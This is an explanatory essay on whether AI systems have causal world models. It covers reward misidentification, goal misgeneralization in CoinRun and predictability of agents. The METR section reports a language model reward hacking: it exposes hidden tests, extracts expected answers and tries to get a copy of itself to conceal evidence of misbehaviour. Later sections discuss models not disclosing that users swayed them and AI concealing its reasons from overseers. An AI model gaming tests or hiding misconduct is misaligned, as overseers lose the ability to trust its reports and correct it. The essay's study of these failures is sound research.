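As with the blood-pressure patients, the formulas differ only in their weights. The expert's choice is evidence of where the prize is because it depends on the prize's location. A random choice gives no such evidence, so the model can learn where the prize is only from the result. If it opens the box and finds a frog, the prize is in the other one.

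The correction requires knowing the direction of causation. If a host waited for the model to choose a box and then put the prize in it, the model's certainty would be justified.

This might affect a language model trained on thousands of radiologists' reports. If the model writes "the left wrist is broken" without access to an X-ray, it may go on to recommend treatment as confidently as a radiologist would, because in its training text that sentence nearly always came from someone who had looked at one.

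This fault is confusion about the world, and Ortega and colleagues describe conditions in which it doesn't arise. If the boxes were made of glass, the model would have all the expert's information, and copying the expert would be safe. Reinforcement learning also normally avoids the fault, because it treats an action as a choice, not as evidence about hidden facts. Ortega and colleagues also show that training can make a sequence model treat its own actions this way. The box game shows that the fault can happen, but it may be rarer in today's language models than in pure imitators, because companies now train language models partly by reinforcement.

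### LeCun on agents that cannot predict consequences

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, is the best-known person to warn that AI could be dangerous because it lacks a world model. In an April 2026 lecture, he complained that everyone was talking about agents (systems that act in the world), although almost none of these systems could predict the outcomes of their actions. He called this a very bad way to produce an action and said "it might be dangerous", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). The world models he wants would predict the results of imagined actions, which puts them on the second level of Pearl's ladder.

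LeCun told an interviewer that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, reports that he makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where he thinks that manipulating symbols is most of what reasoning consists of. It is a large exception. An agent that is good with code can delete a company's records or move its money without knowing much about the physical world. (LeCun also has a stake in the argument. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build world models, and Gamble's investment firm is one of its backers.)

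In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, Yann LeCun says he wants AI to be safe by design, unlike language models, which developers try to make safe by fine-tuning, or further training. The notes to a podcast interview, *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm*, list among its topics why he believes language models are "intrinsically unsafe".

But LeCun does not think AI will wipe out humanity. He told Fortune in autumn 2026 that he wasn't worried about this "at all" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blamed that year's incidents with rogue agents on leaky test environments and poor supervision, and said the agents had done what people asked. The Decoder reports that he considers doomsday scenarios exaggerated because he thinks the danger arises only if systems become autonomous, and that language models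 can't truly plan.

LeCun concludes that today's agents are unsafe to rely on, and also that they won't take over, because they lack a world model. These conclusions are consistent, since an agent that can't predict the effects of its actions is likely to cause accidents and would also be bad at taking over. How bad the accidents get depends mostly on what people allow the agents to control. LeCun's argument is about agents misunderstanding the world, so the case that AI would pursue the wrong things needs different support.

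### Rewards that robots learned to satisfy in the wrong way

It is hard to write down a formula for good service or a helpful answer, so developers often have AI learn from preferences instead. People compare two attempts at a task and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each attempt a score, r. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer attempt B to attempt A is

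$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

so a lead of 2 points for B means a probability of 88 percent. The developers then use reinforcement learning to train the AI to get high scores from the reward model.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this method on simulated robots that had to reach a target with an arm, feed a patient with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. They generated 52,326 comparisons for each task from a true reward they had defined, without human participants, so they could check how well each robot had done. They compared robots trained on the learned reward with robots trained on the true one.

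| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Learned reward earned by robot trained on it | Learned reward earned by robot trained on true reward | Success rate, trained on learned reward | Success rate, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 | 3.4 | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 | 124.0 | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 | 10.3 | 1% | 97% |

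In every task, the reward model gave its highest scores to the robot that did the job worse. So the reinforcement learning had worked, in that the robots had found behaviour that the reward model rated above good feeding or scratching.

The feeding robot shows how this happened. Suppose we measure the spoon's position in centimetres in front of the patient's mouth. In nearly all the training examples the spoon approached from the front, so 5 was better than 10, and 0 was better than 5. The reward model learned that smaller numbers are better, when it should have learned that numbers closer to zero are better. The two rules agree whenever the spoon is in front of the mouth. But positions behind the mouth are negative, so the reward model scored them higher than zero, and the robot moved the spoon behind the patient's head.

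The reaching robot folded its arm and spun very fast. The reward model had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach when comparing training attempts, but it also rewarded the speed of a joint. The robot did much better when Tien and colleagues removed joint speeds and other features irrelevant to reaching from the reward model's input, and it did worse the more of them they left in.

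As with the Pong players, nobody changed the robots' surroundings. A robot that searches for the highest score will tend to find behavior that the reward model overrates, and such behavior is easiest to find outside the training examples. High accuracy is therefore a weak guarantee. Some reward models that were right about more than 99 percent of new comparisons still produced bad robots, because the robots' training made mistakes common that had been rare among ordinary attempts.

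The feeding robot was confused about its objective. A better understanding of spoons and heads would have helped it get the spoon behind the head more smoothly, but would not have corrected that confusion.

### Agents that ran past the coin

Tien's robots learned from a faulty reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that an agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. The agent played CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

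Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in other places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, because they had learned to go right.

An agent like this can look quite successful. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 different levels collected the moved coin 59.13 percent of the time, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The coin often lies in the path of any agent that runs right, so the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

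The agents in the original experiments had two parts: one chose the moves, and the other, called the critic, estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic gave its highest estimates near the wall at the end of the level, and a coin there made no noticeable difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable. If the part choosing the moves had also been aiming for the wall, the agent would have stopped there or gone back to it. Instead, in all 114 attempts in which the agent reached the wall, it ran straight through and kept going right. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin.

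In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. Langosco and colleagues then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designers wanted the agent to find lines or yellow things, and its training was consistent with either goal.

A third game rewarded agents for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys, half of which were now useless. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that are simpler than the real one or give more frequent feedback. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people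 who care more about food and love.

### Why competence need not correct the goal

An agent in new conditions can fail by losing its abilities or by using them for the wrong purpose. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes. One is that the path comes from an agent pursuing some reward, and the other is that it comes from a policy that nobody has optimized for anything. Let p_agt(τ) and p_dev(τ) be the probability of the path under each explanation. The agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little of the intended reward and, on average,

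$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

The researchers tested the definition on a small grid. One path led efficiently to where the goal used to be, and they calculated a probability of over 99 percent that it came from an agent pursuing something. For another path, which got stuck after the starting point had moved, the probability was about 7 percent. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, so nobody can simply run it on a modern AI system.

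Langosco and colleagues suggest that pursuing the wrong goal may be more dangerous than incompetence, which causes accidents, because a competent agent can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad results. They warn that an advanced system with the wrong goal might deceive its operators or stop them from shutting it down, and that people could lose control of their future.

The warning from Langosco and colleagues is much more pessimistic than LeCun's view and rests on a different premise. LeCun thinks AI lacks a model of its effects. The warning is most serious for AI that has such a model but lacks a correct idea of what its training was for, since an agent has to understand a good deal to deceive people on purpose.

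The theorems about capable agents don't show that an agent will pursue the right goal, because they take its goal as given. An agent with "go right" as its goal could satisfy them perfectly, and it would run past more coins as its model of the level improved.

One can reasonably object to drawing large conclusions from small video games. The points are a CoinRun agent's only information about what its designers want. A language model has read a great deal about what people want, and its developers can tell it in plain words to get the coin, so it might settle on the intended goal where a CoinRun agent couldn't. But understanding a request is different from acting on it, as in the case of the shop assistant and the contaminated soup.

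### When a language model cheats on purpose

Language models sometimes score well on a measure without doing what it is meant to test, which is called reward hacking. METR (2026), an organisation that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks, found so much reward hacking in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not reliably estimate the model's time horizon, a measure of its ability. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

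METR's usual method, which counts cheating as failure, gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes as nearly seven working weeks. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

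GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating may not be causal confusion. A confused agent should do worse on the measure it was trained on when conditions change. The CoinRun agents earned fewer points when the coin moved because they were no longer going after what earned points. Sol's cheating, however, raised its score unless someone noticed and marked it down.

The methods also seem too well aimed to be the result of confusion. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal the contents of a hidden set of tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It would help the model to know that hidden tests exist, that they decide the score, and that a submission can expose them. This is causal knowledge, which suggests that it had a good model of the test. METR also observed the model reasoning a lot about the evaluation itself, and OpenAI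 told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

A simpler possible explanation is that the model met similar tests in training and learned tricks that worked on them, as a robot might learn by accident to block its off-switch. METR adds that the wording of the task and the prompts can affect how often a model cheats. But rote tricks would have to fit new tasks closely enough to expose their hidden tests, and it would be odd for a model with no idea of what its overseers might do to try to hide evidence from them.

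These results count against the premise that AI has no causal model, at least for software, which LeCun also treats as an exception. They don't count against the worry that AI will pursue the wrong goals. In training, passing the tests and doing the task usually go together, as the coin and the end of the level did, and a model may come to pursue passing the tests. It may do so while knowing exactly what people wanted, in which case "confusion" doesn't describe the problem well.

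Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent might learn a better goal if training helped it identify the true cause of its reward. This would work in CoinRun, where the true cause is the coin. The remedy looks doubtful in a programming test, where the scoring program directly causes the reward. An agent that understood this perfectly would know that it could get its reward by doing the task or by interfering with the scorer, and interfering is sometimes easier. A better causal model could therefore correct the mistake seen in CoinRun but also make an agent more effective at interfering with the scorer.

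For the moment, METR thinks that limited ability does more than good intentions to prevent a catastrophic loss of control, and expects intentions to matter more as abilities grow. (METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post before publication. METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.)

### How far the remedies work

A few more varied training examples can help an AI learn the intended goal. In CoinRun, when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it, and randomizing it in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

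The problem was harder to fix in the maze. Langosco and colleagues first always put the cheese in the top right corner, then let it appear in larger and larger regions around that corner. The agents improved, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though location no longer predicted exactly where the cheese was.

Varied training also has to vary the feature that the agent might wrongly follow. CoinRun generates endless different levels so that agents learn general skills, but its agents ran past the coin because the coin's position had not varied in training. Developers have to suspect that an agent might be following the wrong feature before they can separate it from the right one. That is easy with a coin, but harder if the worry is that an AI behaves well only because people are watching. They would then need training situations in which the AI has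 a real chance to escape their control, or wrongly thinks it does. Giving it a real chance defeats the purpose, and a false one is hard to arrange if the model reasons about whether it is in a test.

Experiments can find the right feature without anyone guessing it in advance. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network that could act on any chosen subset of its inputs and ignore the rest. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion subsets, so they tested the network on only some of them, recorded the total reward each time, and estimated from this how much each input helped. On the two control tasks, a few tens of attempts were enough to identify the true causes and recover most of the lost performance. A rival method needed about 1,500 attempts to do as well on one of these tasks. The experiments also greatly improved performance in all three Atari games.

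The method depends on each input representing a single feature. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled the inputs of a control task so that each mixed several features, the results got worse. They acknowledged that they had tested the method only in fairly simple artificial settings. The method also depends on a reward that reliably shows which subset of inputs is right. If a language model has learned to fool the scorer, running more experiments and keeping whatever scores best would select for that behavior.

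The other possibility is to ask people. De Haan and colleagues also had their system ask an expert what to do in situations where the candidate policies disagreed most. This helped on the control tasks but not in the Atari games, probably because agreeing with the expert isn't the same as playing well. Tien and colleagues recommend collecting new preferences as the robot learns, so that the comparisons include its new behaviour. A person who saw a spoon travelling behind a patient's head would quickly choose the alternative. But people's preferences contain mistakes, and Tien and colleagues found that noise in the preferences can make the reward model's confusion worse.

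Human correction works best on failures that people can see. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because OpenAI had caught and reported it and would probably have caught something worse. METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed much less of this behaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection.

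## Whether people can predict and explain such a system

Overseers who could predict what an AI will do, or find out why it did something, wouldn't have to wait for it to misbehave openly. Pearl and Mackenzie regard opacity as inevitable in a system on the lowest level of the ladder of causation. An observer can test this claim by trying to predict what the system will do in new conditions, asking it for its reasons, or looking for the reasons inside it.

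### Two models behind the same behaviour

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. It has learned exactly how often each works on its current patients. A hospital wants to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at the higher of two levels. Can someone who has watched the AI for years tell which treatment it will choose for these patients?

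That depends on the AI's internal model of the patients. Bellot and colleagues describe two models it might have, both with five equally common types of patient. The table shows which treatments would cure each type.

| Patient type | Blood pressure without the drug | Cured by, without the drug (both models) | Cured by, with the drug (model 1) | Cured by, with the drug (model 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
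| 1 | Higher | B | B | B |
| 2 | Lower | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | Lower | A | B | A |
| 4 | Higher | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Lower | Neither | B | A |
| Recovery rate | | A 40%, B 60% | A 20%, B 80% | A 80%, B 40% |

Without the drug, an AI with either model will choose B. With the drug, an AI with model 1 will still choose B, but one with model 2 will switch to A. The models make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already at the higher level, but different predictions for the other types, whom nobody has seen with higher blood pressure. Since the models match in every case so far, people can't tell which one the AI has, however long they watch it.

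This follows from the causal hierarchy theorem. The observer has records of what happens under each treatment but needs to know what the AI predicts when something other than the treatment sets the blood pressure.

In practice, the hospital could enter an imaginary patient who takes the second drug and see what the AI recommends. The limit matters most for conditions that nobody thinks to test, or that nobody can simulate convincingly.

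### What an observer can rule out

Bellot and colleagues call an AI weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one of its possible decisions, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. If the AI is choosing between only two treatments, the two definitions are equivalent.

For the medical AI, the observer knows only about types 1 and 4, who make up 40 percent of patients. B cures both types and A cures only one, which gives B a lead of 20 percentage points. The remaining 60 percent of patients could shift this lead by up to 60 points in either direction, so the AI might believe that B's lead is anything from −40 to +80 points, and the observer can't rule out either treatment.

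He could rule out A only if

$$P_B(Y=1, Z=1) - P_A(Y=1, Z=1) > 1 - P(Z=1)$$

where Y = 1 means that the patient recovers and Z = 1 means higher blood pressure. The left side is B's lead among the patients who have higher blood pressure without the drug, and the right side is the share of patients who don't. (This version assumes that the treatments don't affect blood pressure.) Suppose 80 percent of patients already had higher blood pressure, and B cured all of them while A cured half. B's lead would be 40 points and the unknown share only 20, so the AI would have to choose B.

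An AI is therefore easier to predict under new conditions if those conditions were already common in its old environment. Watching it in several different environments also helps. But Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer who knows only that the causes of blood pressure have changed, and not how, cannot rule out any action by the AI, whatever it has done before.

All these results assume that the AI has a causal world model. They also assume that it is right about the effects of its decisions in training, that it chooses whatever is best according to its model, and that the observer knows what it is trying to achieve. So an AI can be unpredictable even if it has the kind of model that Pearl finds missing. To show that AI without such a model is harder to control, one would also have to argue that lacking the model, or having a poor one, makes prediction harder.

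The medical example offers some support for this. When Bellot and colleagues allowed each of the AI's probabilities about its current patients to be off by up to 10 percentage points, the possible range for B's lead widened to between −55 and +88 points.

Doubt about the AI's objective can make the forecast even less certain. If the AI pursues its own idea of health, and that idea is sure to match the real one in only 90 percent of the cases where a patient recovers, the range is −64 to +82. If the observer doesn't know how the two ideas relate, the range is −100 to +100, and the AI's past behaviour doesn't help the forecast.

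### What the AI believes about fairness and harm

An observer might also want to know whether an AI considers its own decisions fair. Bellot and colleagues count a decision as fair if, according to the AI's model, the person would have done equally well as a member of another group. Suppose that 70 percent of the women an AI treats recover. The AI would behave the same way whether it believed that none of these women would have recovered if they had been men, that all of them would have, or anything in between. So an observer can't show from behaviour alone that the AI thinks its decisions are unfair, or that it thinks they are close to fair.

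An observer can at least work out a range for an AI's beliefs about harm, unlike its beliefs about fairness. Bellot and colleagues count a treatment as harming a patient if she would have recovered with the alternative. Treatment A cures 40 percent of the original patients, so an AI that knows this can't believe that giving them B instead harms more than 40 percent, though it might believe that B harms nobody. In their introduction, Bellot and colleagues don't make this distinction, and say that nobody can infer either kind of belief from behaviour.

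### Asking the AI why it did it

"Why did you do that?" is a counterfactual question. A doctor who says she chose a treatment because of the patient's age implies that she might have chosen differently for someone younger. Researchers can therefore test an AI's explanation by changing the input. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that says dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals do. Anyone who believes the explanation will expect the model to say that starfish swim too. If it says they don't, its explanation was a poor guide to its behaviour.

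Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran such a test on 18 language models. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained their answers. Other models then predicted how each would answer 7,000 similar questions, which differed from the originals in at most two details. They made each prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

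$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

so an explanation that raises accuracy from 80 to 85 percent scores 25 percent, because it corrects a quarter of the errors.

The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 percent, so their explanations helped, but most of the errors remained. In 5 to 15 percent of cases, an explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run into four men instead of swerving into four women. Its explanation was that the numbers were equal and that it was following a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men.

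Much of the benefit may not depend on self-knowledge. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the score usually fell only a little. For the GPT-5 models, it fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent. They take the difference as evidence that models have some special access to their own reasons, but the unrelated models' explanations were nearly as useful.

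Random variation in a model's answers also limits the score. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that language models can give different answers and explanations on different runs. For Qwen3-32B, one of the models Mayne and colleagues tested, even a perfect predictor could have scored only about 78 percent because the model's answers varied. The actual score was 35.6 percent, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100 percent.

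### Explaining odd behaviour

Explanations did worse when the behaviour was odder. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for surprising responses to mostly real user prompts, then edited the prompts to find the causes. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code that generates random numbers, giving the range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. The code's two inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

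Karvonen and colleagues asked two other models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to explain their own odd behaviour. The explanations didn't help other models predict the effects of such edits. The researchers suggest that Mayne and colleagues may have got more positive results because their models had an easier task, classifying cases from neat tables.

In another test, the researchers added hints to questions, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and asked the models whether their answers would have been different without the hint. Qwen3-8B nearly always answered yes, whether or not the hint had mattered, while Qwen3.5-397B nearly always answered no. When a user's opinion had swayed Qwen3.5-397B, it never reported this.

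Training on the results of tens of thousands of prompt edits improved both models. Afterward, Qwen3-8B recognized 82 percent of the cases in which a user's opinion had changed its answer, and wrongly reported a change in 9 percent of the others. The larger model improved less and still recognized only 11 percent of such changes. Qwen3-8B didn't seem to gain this ability through introspection, because a different model trained on the same results predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour just as well.

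### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can omit what decided the answer. Karvonen and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a list of 14 television shows and asked it to write a story about two of them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. The show was also first on the list. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 attempts.

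*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports that when models gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions, their reasoning was 96 percent as similar as when the answers matched. GPT-4o was an exception, as its reasoning did change with its answer. A reader would have trouble telling from such similar texts why the answers differed. The reasoning may still have affected the answers, since changing one step can reverse a conclusion.

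Models sometimes seem to leave a reason out of their answers even though it was available to them. *Lie to Me* (2026), another test with hints, reports that models' reasoning acknowledged hints more often than their answers to users did. Models also acknowledged social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking rules. The comparison between reasoning and answers relied on keyword matching, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a model that mentions a hint in its reasoning has detected it.

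### Looking inside

Researchers can also study a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools for this. One answers questions about the activations, another describes them in ordinary language, and the third breaks them down into labelled features. In earlier studies, all three had helped uncover odd behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models.

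Claude Opus 4.8 predicted whether particular edits would change Gemma's behaviour. With only the conversation transcript, it ranked a real cause above a false one about 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. None of the tools improved on this.

In one failure, a user asked Gemma about the goals that people set on a streaming site, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions of Gemma's activations repeatedly mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

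The descriptions usually included both the feature that mattered and the behaviour it led to, but only 3 of 479 included a statement that one caused the other. This left Opus on the lowest level of Pearl's ladder, trying to infer causes from things that appeared together. The researchers did not let it run experiments, because that would have given it the answer.

People studying a real system can experiment on it, and Karvonen and colleagues spent only one or two dollars investigating each odd behaviour. But some causes are hard to isolate by editing a prompt. For example, if a model behaves well because it treats the prompt as a likely test, and its output doesn't mention this, there may be no edit that removes this cause and changes nothing else.

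### Extracting a world model as a means of oversight

Richens and colleagues propose a way around some of these difficulties. Agents may become competent in environments that people don't understand well enough to check the agents' plans. But if capable agents must have world models, people could recover those models from the agents' choices, as with the robot and the sticky door, and use them to check the plans. The recovered model becomes more accurate as agents master longer goals, so the method should work best on the agents that most need checking. It also doesn't require access to an agent's weights or activations.

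On this view, less competent systems are more opaque. If a robot is bad at carrying out its goals, the button it presses may reveal little about how the door works. Richens and colleagues add that an agent could know a lot about its environment but plan badly, so the method might underestimate what it knows.

The method was tested in a 20-state world, and a complete model of that world consists of 2,000 probabilities. A world described by 50 yes-or-no facts has over a quadrillion states, and a language model that works in an office deals with many more facts. *From Word to World* (2025) takes a more direct approach and trains language models to predict what will happen next in text-based environments. With enough suitable training, the models kept track of events over many steps. Their reliability depended on how well the training covered the behaviour in question and how complex the environment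 was. But training a model to make predictions doesn't reveal what an existing agent expects.

Even a perfect version of the extraction method couldn't distinguish the two models in the medical example. It would infer recovery rates of 40 and 60 percent from the AI's choices for current patients, and those rates are the same in both models. The observer would have to ask about patients on the second drug, much as we asked the doctor about the town with the closed well.

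As with the doctor and her scans, the method works only if we know what the agent is trying to achieve. Otherwise, we can't tell whether a medical AI chose A because it believes A works better or because it isn't trying to cure the patient. An agent that recognized the questions as an audit could also choose its answers to mislead us.

### What a better causal model would leave unexplained

Suppose the medical AI had the correct causal model, including the effects of the second drug. The hospital could run a trial, see which treatment worked better, and expect the AI to choose that one. People often predict what experts will do in the same way, by assuming the experts know how things work. That assumption fails for an AI whose model is wrong in ways nobody has discovered. This is probably the best reason to think a missing causal model makes AI harder to predict, though it only applies when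 people know what the AI is trying to do.

But opacity doesn't always come from a missing causal model. AlphaGo, which Pearl and Mackenzie use to illustrate the problem, looks ahead using the rules of Go, which specify exactly what each move does to the board. Its choices are hard to explain mainly because they depend on a very large network. The farmer's gate program has no causal model, yet anyone can calculate from its two weights that it will open the gate for a yellow school bus. So a system on the lowest level of the ladder can be transparent, although Pearl and Mackenzie believe opacity is inevitable there, and moving up the ladder wouldn't necessarily make an opaque system easier to explain.

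Bad self-explanations have a different cause. An AI could have an excellent model of medicine but a poor model of itself. Training the Qwen models on data about how their answers changed when someone changed the prompt improved their self-explanations. These data are the results of interventions, so Pearl is right that this kind of data matters, but developers can easily produce it and train on it.

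An AI with a better causal model would probably be better at concealing its reasons, because doing so requires predicting what its overseers will conclude from what they see. GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly tried to have evidence of its misbehaviour concealed, which suggests that this concern is already more than theoretical. An AI that understands its overseers better might be easier to predict while it shares their goals, but much harder to predict once it doesn't.

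## Whether current AI systems lack causal models

Both readings start from the premise that today's AI has no causal model, or only a poor one. Pearl revised his view in 2023. He and Mackenzie had written in *The Book of Why* that AI programs were still on the lowest level of the ladder of causation. When Mackenzie asked him whether that had changed, Pearl said the ladder's restrictions "do not hold anymore", because language models learn from text, and text may contain information from the second and third levels.

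The causal hierarchy theorem still holds, because such text is more than lower-level data. Pearl later told The Peterman Pod that this is how language models can explain and predict so well without breaking his rule. He said the models also take on the biases of the people who wrote the text.

### Pearl's two tests

Pearl tested ChatGPT on the firing squad example from his book. In the example, a prisoner has been shot dead, and the question is what would have happened if the first soldier had not fired. ChatGPT at first digressed, noting for example that shooting people is dangerous. With more prompting, it said that the second soldier could still have killed the prisoner. Once told that each soldier always fires on the signal and that one shot is enough, it answered that the prisoner would still be dead, and Pearl gave this answer an A+.

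But he didn't think ChatGPT had a causal model. He said it had no structure into which it could fit new knowledge, so anyone who asked about another problem of the same form, "say about inoculations", would have to prompt it again from scratch. Suppose a health office writes to two clinics, each clinic inoculates a child whenever it gets the letter, and one inoculation is enough. Anyone who has understood the firing squad as a graph can tell at once whether the child would be protected if the first clinic had turned her away, because the graph is the same.

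Pearl's second test is harder. The system gets raw data on patients, smoking and cancer, and can run some experiments, but it has no access to articles in which people have already interpreted such data. It passes if it can work as an automated scientist. He thinks today's language models can't.

The permission to experiment matters because without it a human scientist would often fail too. Pearl admits that raw data would put language models "in the same difficulty as you are". A language model also can't forget what it has read, but researchers can give the variables meaningless names so that nothing it has read about smoking will help. It will still know a lot about statistical methods, as a human scientist does.

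Pearl also describes a language model as an average of all the judgments that people have put on the Internet. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, calls this a misconception. A trained model assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and the one it produces depends on the prompt and on how the developers sample. Lin also distinguishes a model's training from the system people use. If developers connect a model to tools, the results of its actions come back to it as new text. An AI that changes a line of code and runs the program again is collecting data on interventions, even if it began by imitating text.

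### What a high score proves

By 2023, researchers disagreed about the evidence. Kıcıman and colleagues reported that language models scored highly at naming causes, while Zečević and colleagues argued that the models might be "causal parrots". Jin and colleagues tested models without familiar facts by describing correlations between variables and asking which causal conclusions followed. Most language models did badly on this test, according to *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025), which repeated it with newer reasoning models.

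Models now find a cause almost as well as people do if the text states it. In *METER* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro got 93.5 percent of such questions right, compared with 95.8 percent for people. The task doesn't require a large model, since one with 4 billion parameters did about as well as one with 32 billion. On counterfactual questions, the reasoning model Qwen3-Next-Thinking got 72.5 percent right, while people got 91.0 percent.

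Models have done even better on CLADDER, a program by Jin and colleagues that generates yes-or-no questions on all three levels of the ladder and computes the right answers. Reasoning models regularly score above 90 percent. But Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found that the questions contain shortcuts. Many describe a causal graph, give the probability of an outcome with and without a treatment, and ask whether the treatment would make the outcome more likely. Comparing the two probabilities nearly always gives the right answer.

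This is the same raw comparison that could mislead a doctor about the blood-pressure patients. CLADDER evidently contains few questions where this comparison is misleading, so a model can do well on the benchmark without using the graph.

Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical method that combines many decision trees, on superficial features of the questions, and it got 87 percent right. Removing the background and the causal graph from the questions lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When the researchers removed numbers needed for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. On one question, GPT-5.2 went from always right to almost always wrong after the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working".

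Jin and colleagues replaced the nouns with nonsense words and found almost no change in the scores. This seems to rule out remembered facts as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut that compares two numbers, because that shortcut works whatever the nouns are.

Clarke and colleagues then gave frontier models CounterBench, a similar test from a different team. The models scored between 48.6 and 52.2 percent, about the same as tossing a coin, while the random forest scored 79.1 percent. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models most likely learned CLADDER's patterns from copies of its questions in their training data.

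This means CLADDER isn't evidence that language models reason about causes, but it doesn't prove that they can't, because a model that can reason might still use a shortcut that works. Every frontier model also does no better than chance on questions that a random forest mostly gets right. That is odd, and the test setup may be part of the reason.

### New stories with data

A better test would use new stories and require calculations that a model can't skip. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) generates a causal graph, writes a story that fits it, and produces a table of data from the graph. The model being tested can write and run code but can't access the internet. Some questions have no answer, and the model should say so.

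In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. How easily water passes through the soil affects both the decision to irrigate and the erosion, but nobody has measured it. A simple comparison of irrigated and unirrigated fields would therefore mix the effect of irrigation with the effect of the soil. The subsidy affects erosion only through irrigation, but it influences only some farmers' decisions, so researchers can't use it to determine irrigation's average effect on all fields without further assumptions.

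These are the results for five of the twelve models on yes-or-no tasks, which include deciding whether a question can be answered. The realistic exam had about 34 of these tasks, and the hard exam had about 100.

| Model | Realistic exam | Hard exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 69.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5% | 83.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 85.4% |
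| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2% | 47.4% |

(Claude Fable 5.1 refused some tasks in the realistic exam for safety reasons, which lowered its score.)

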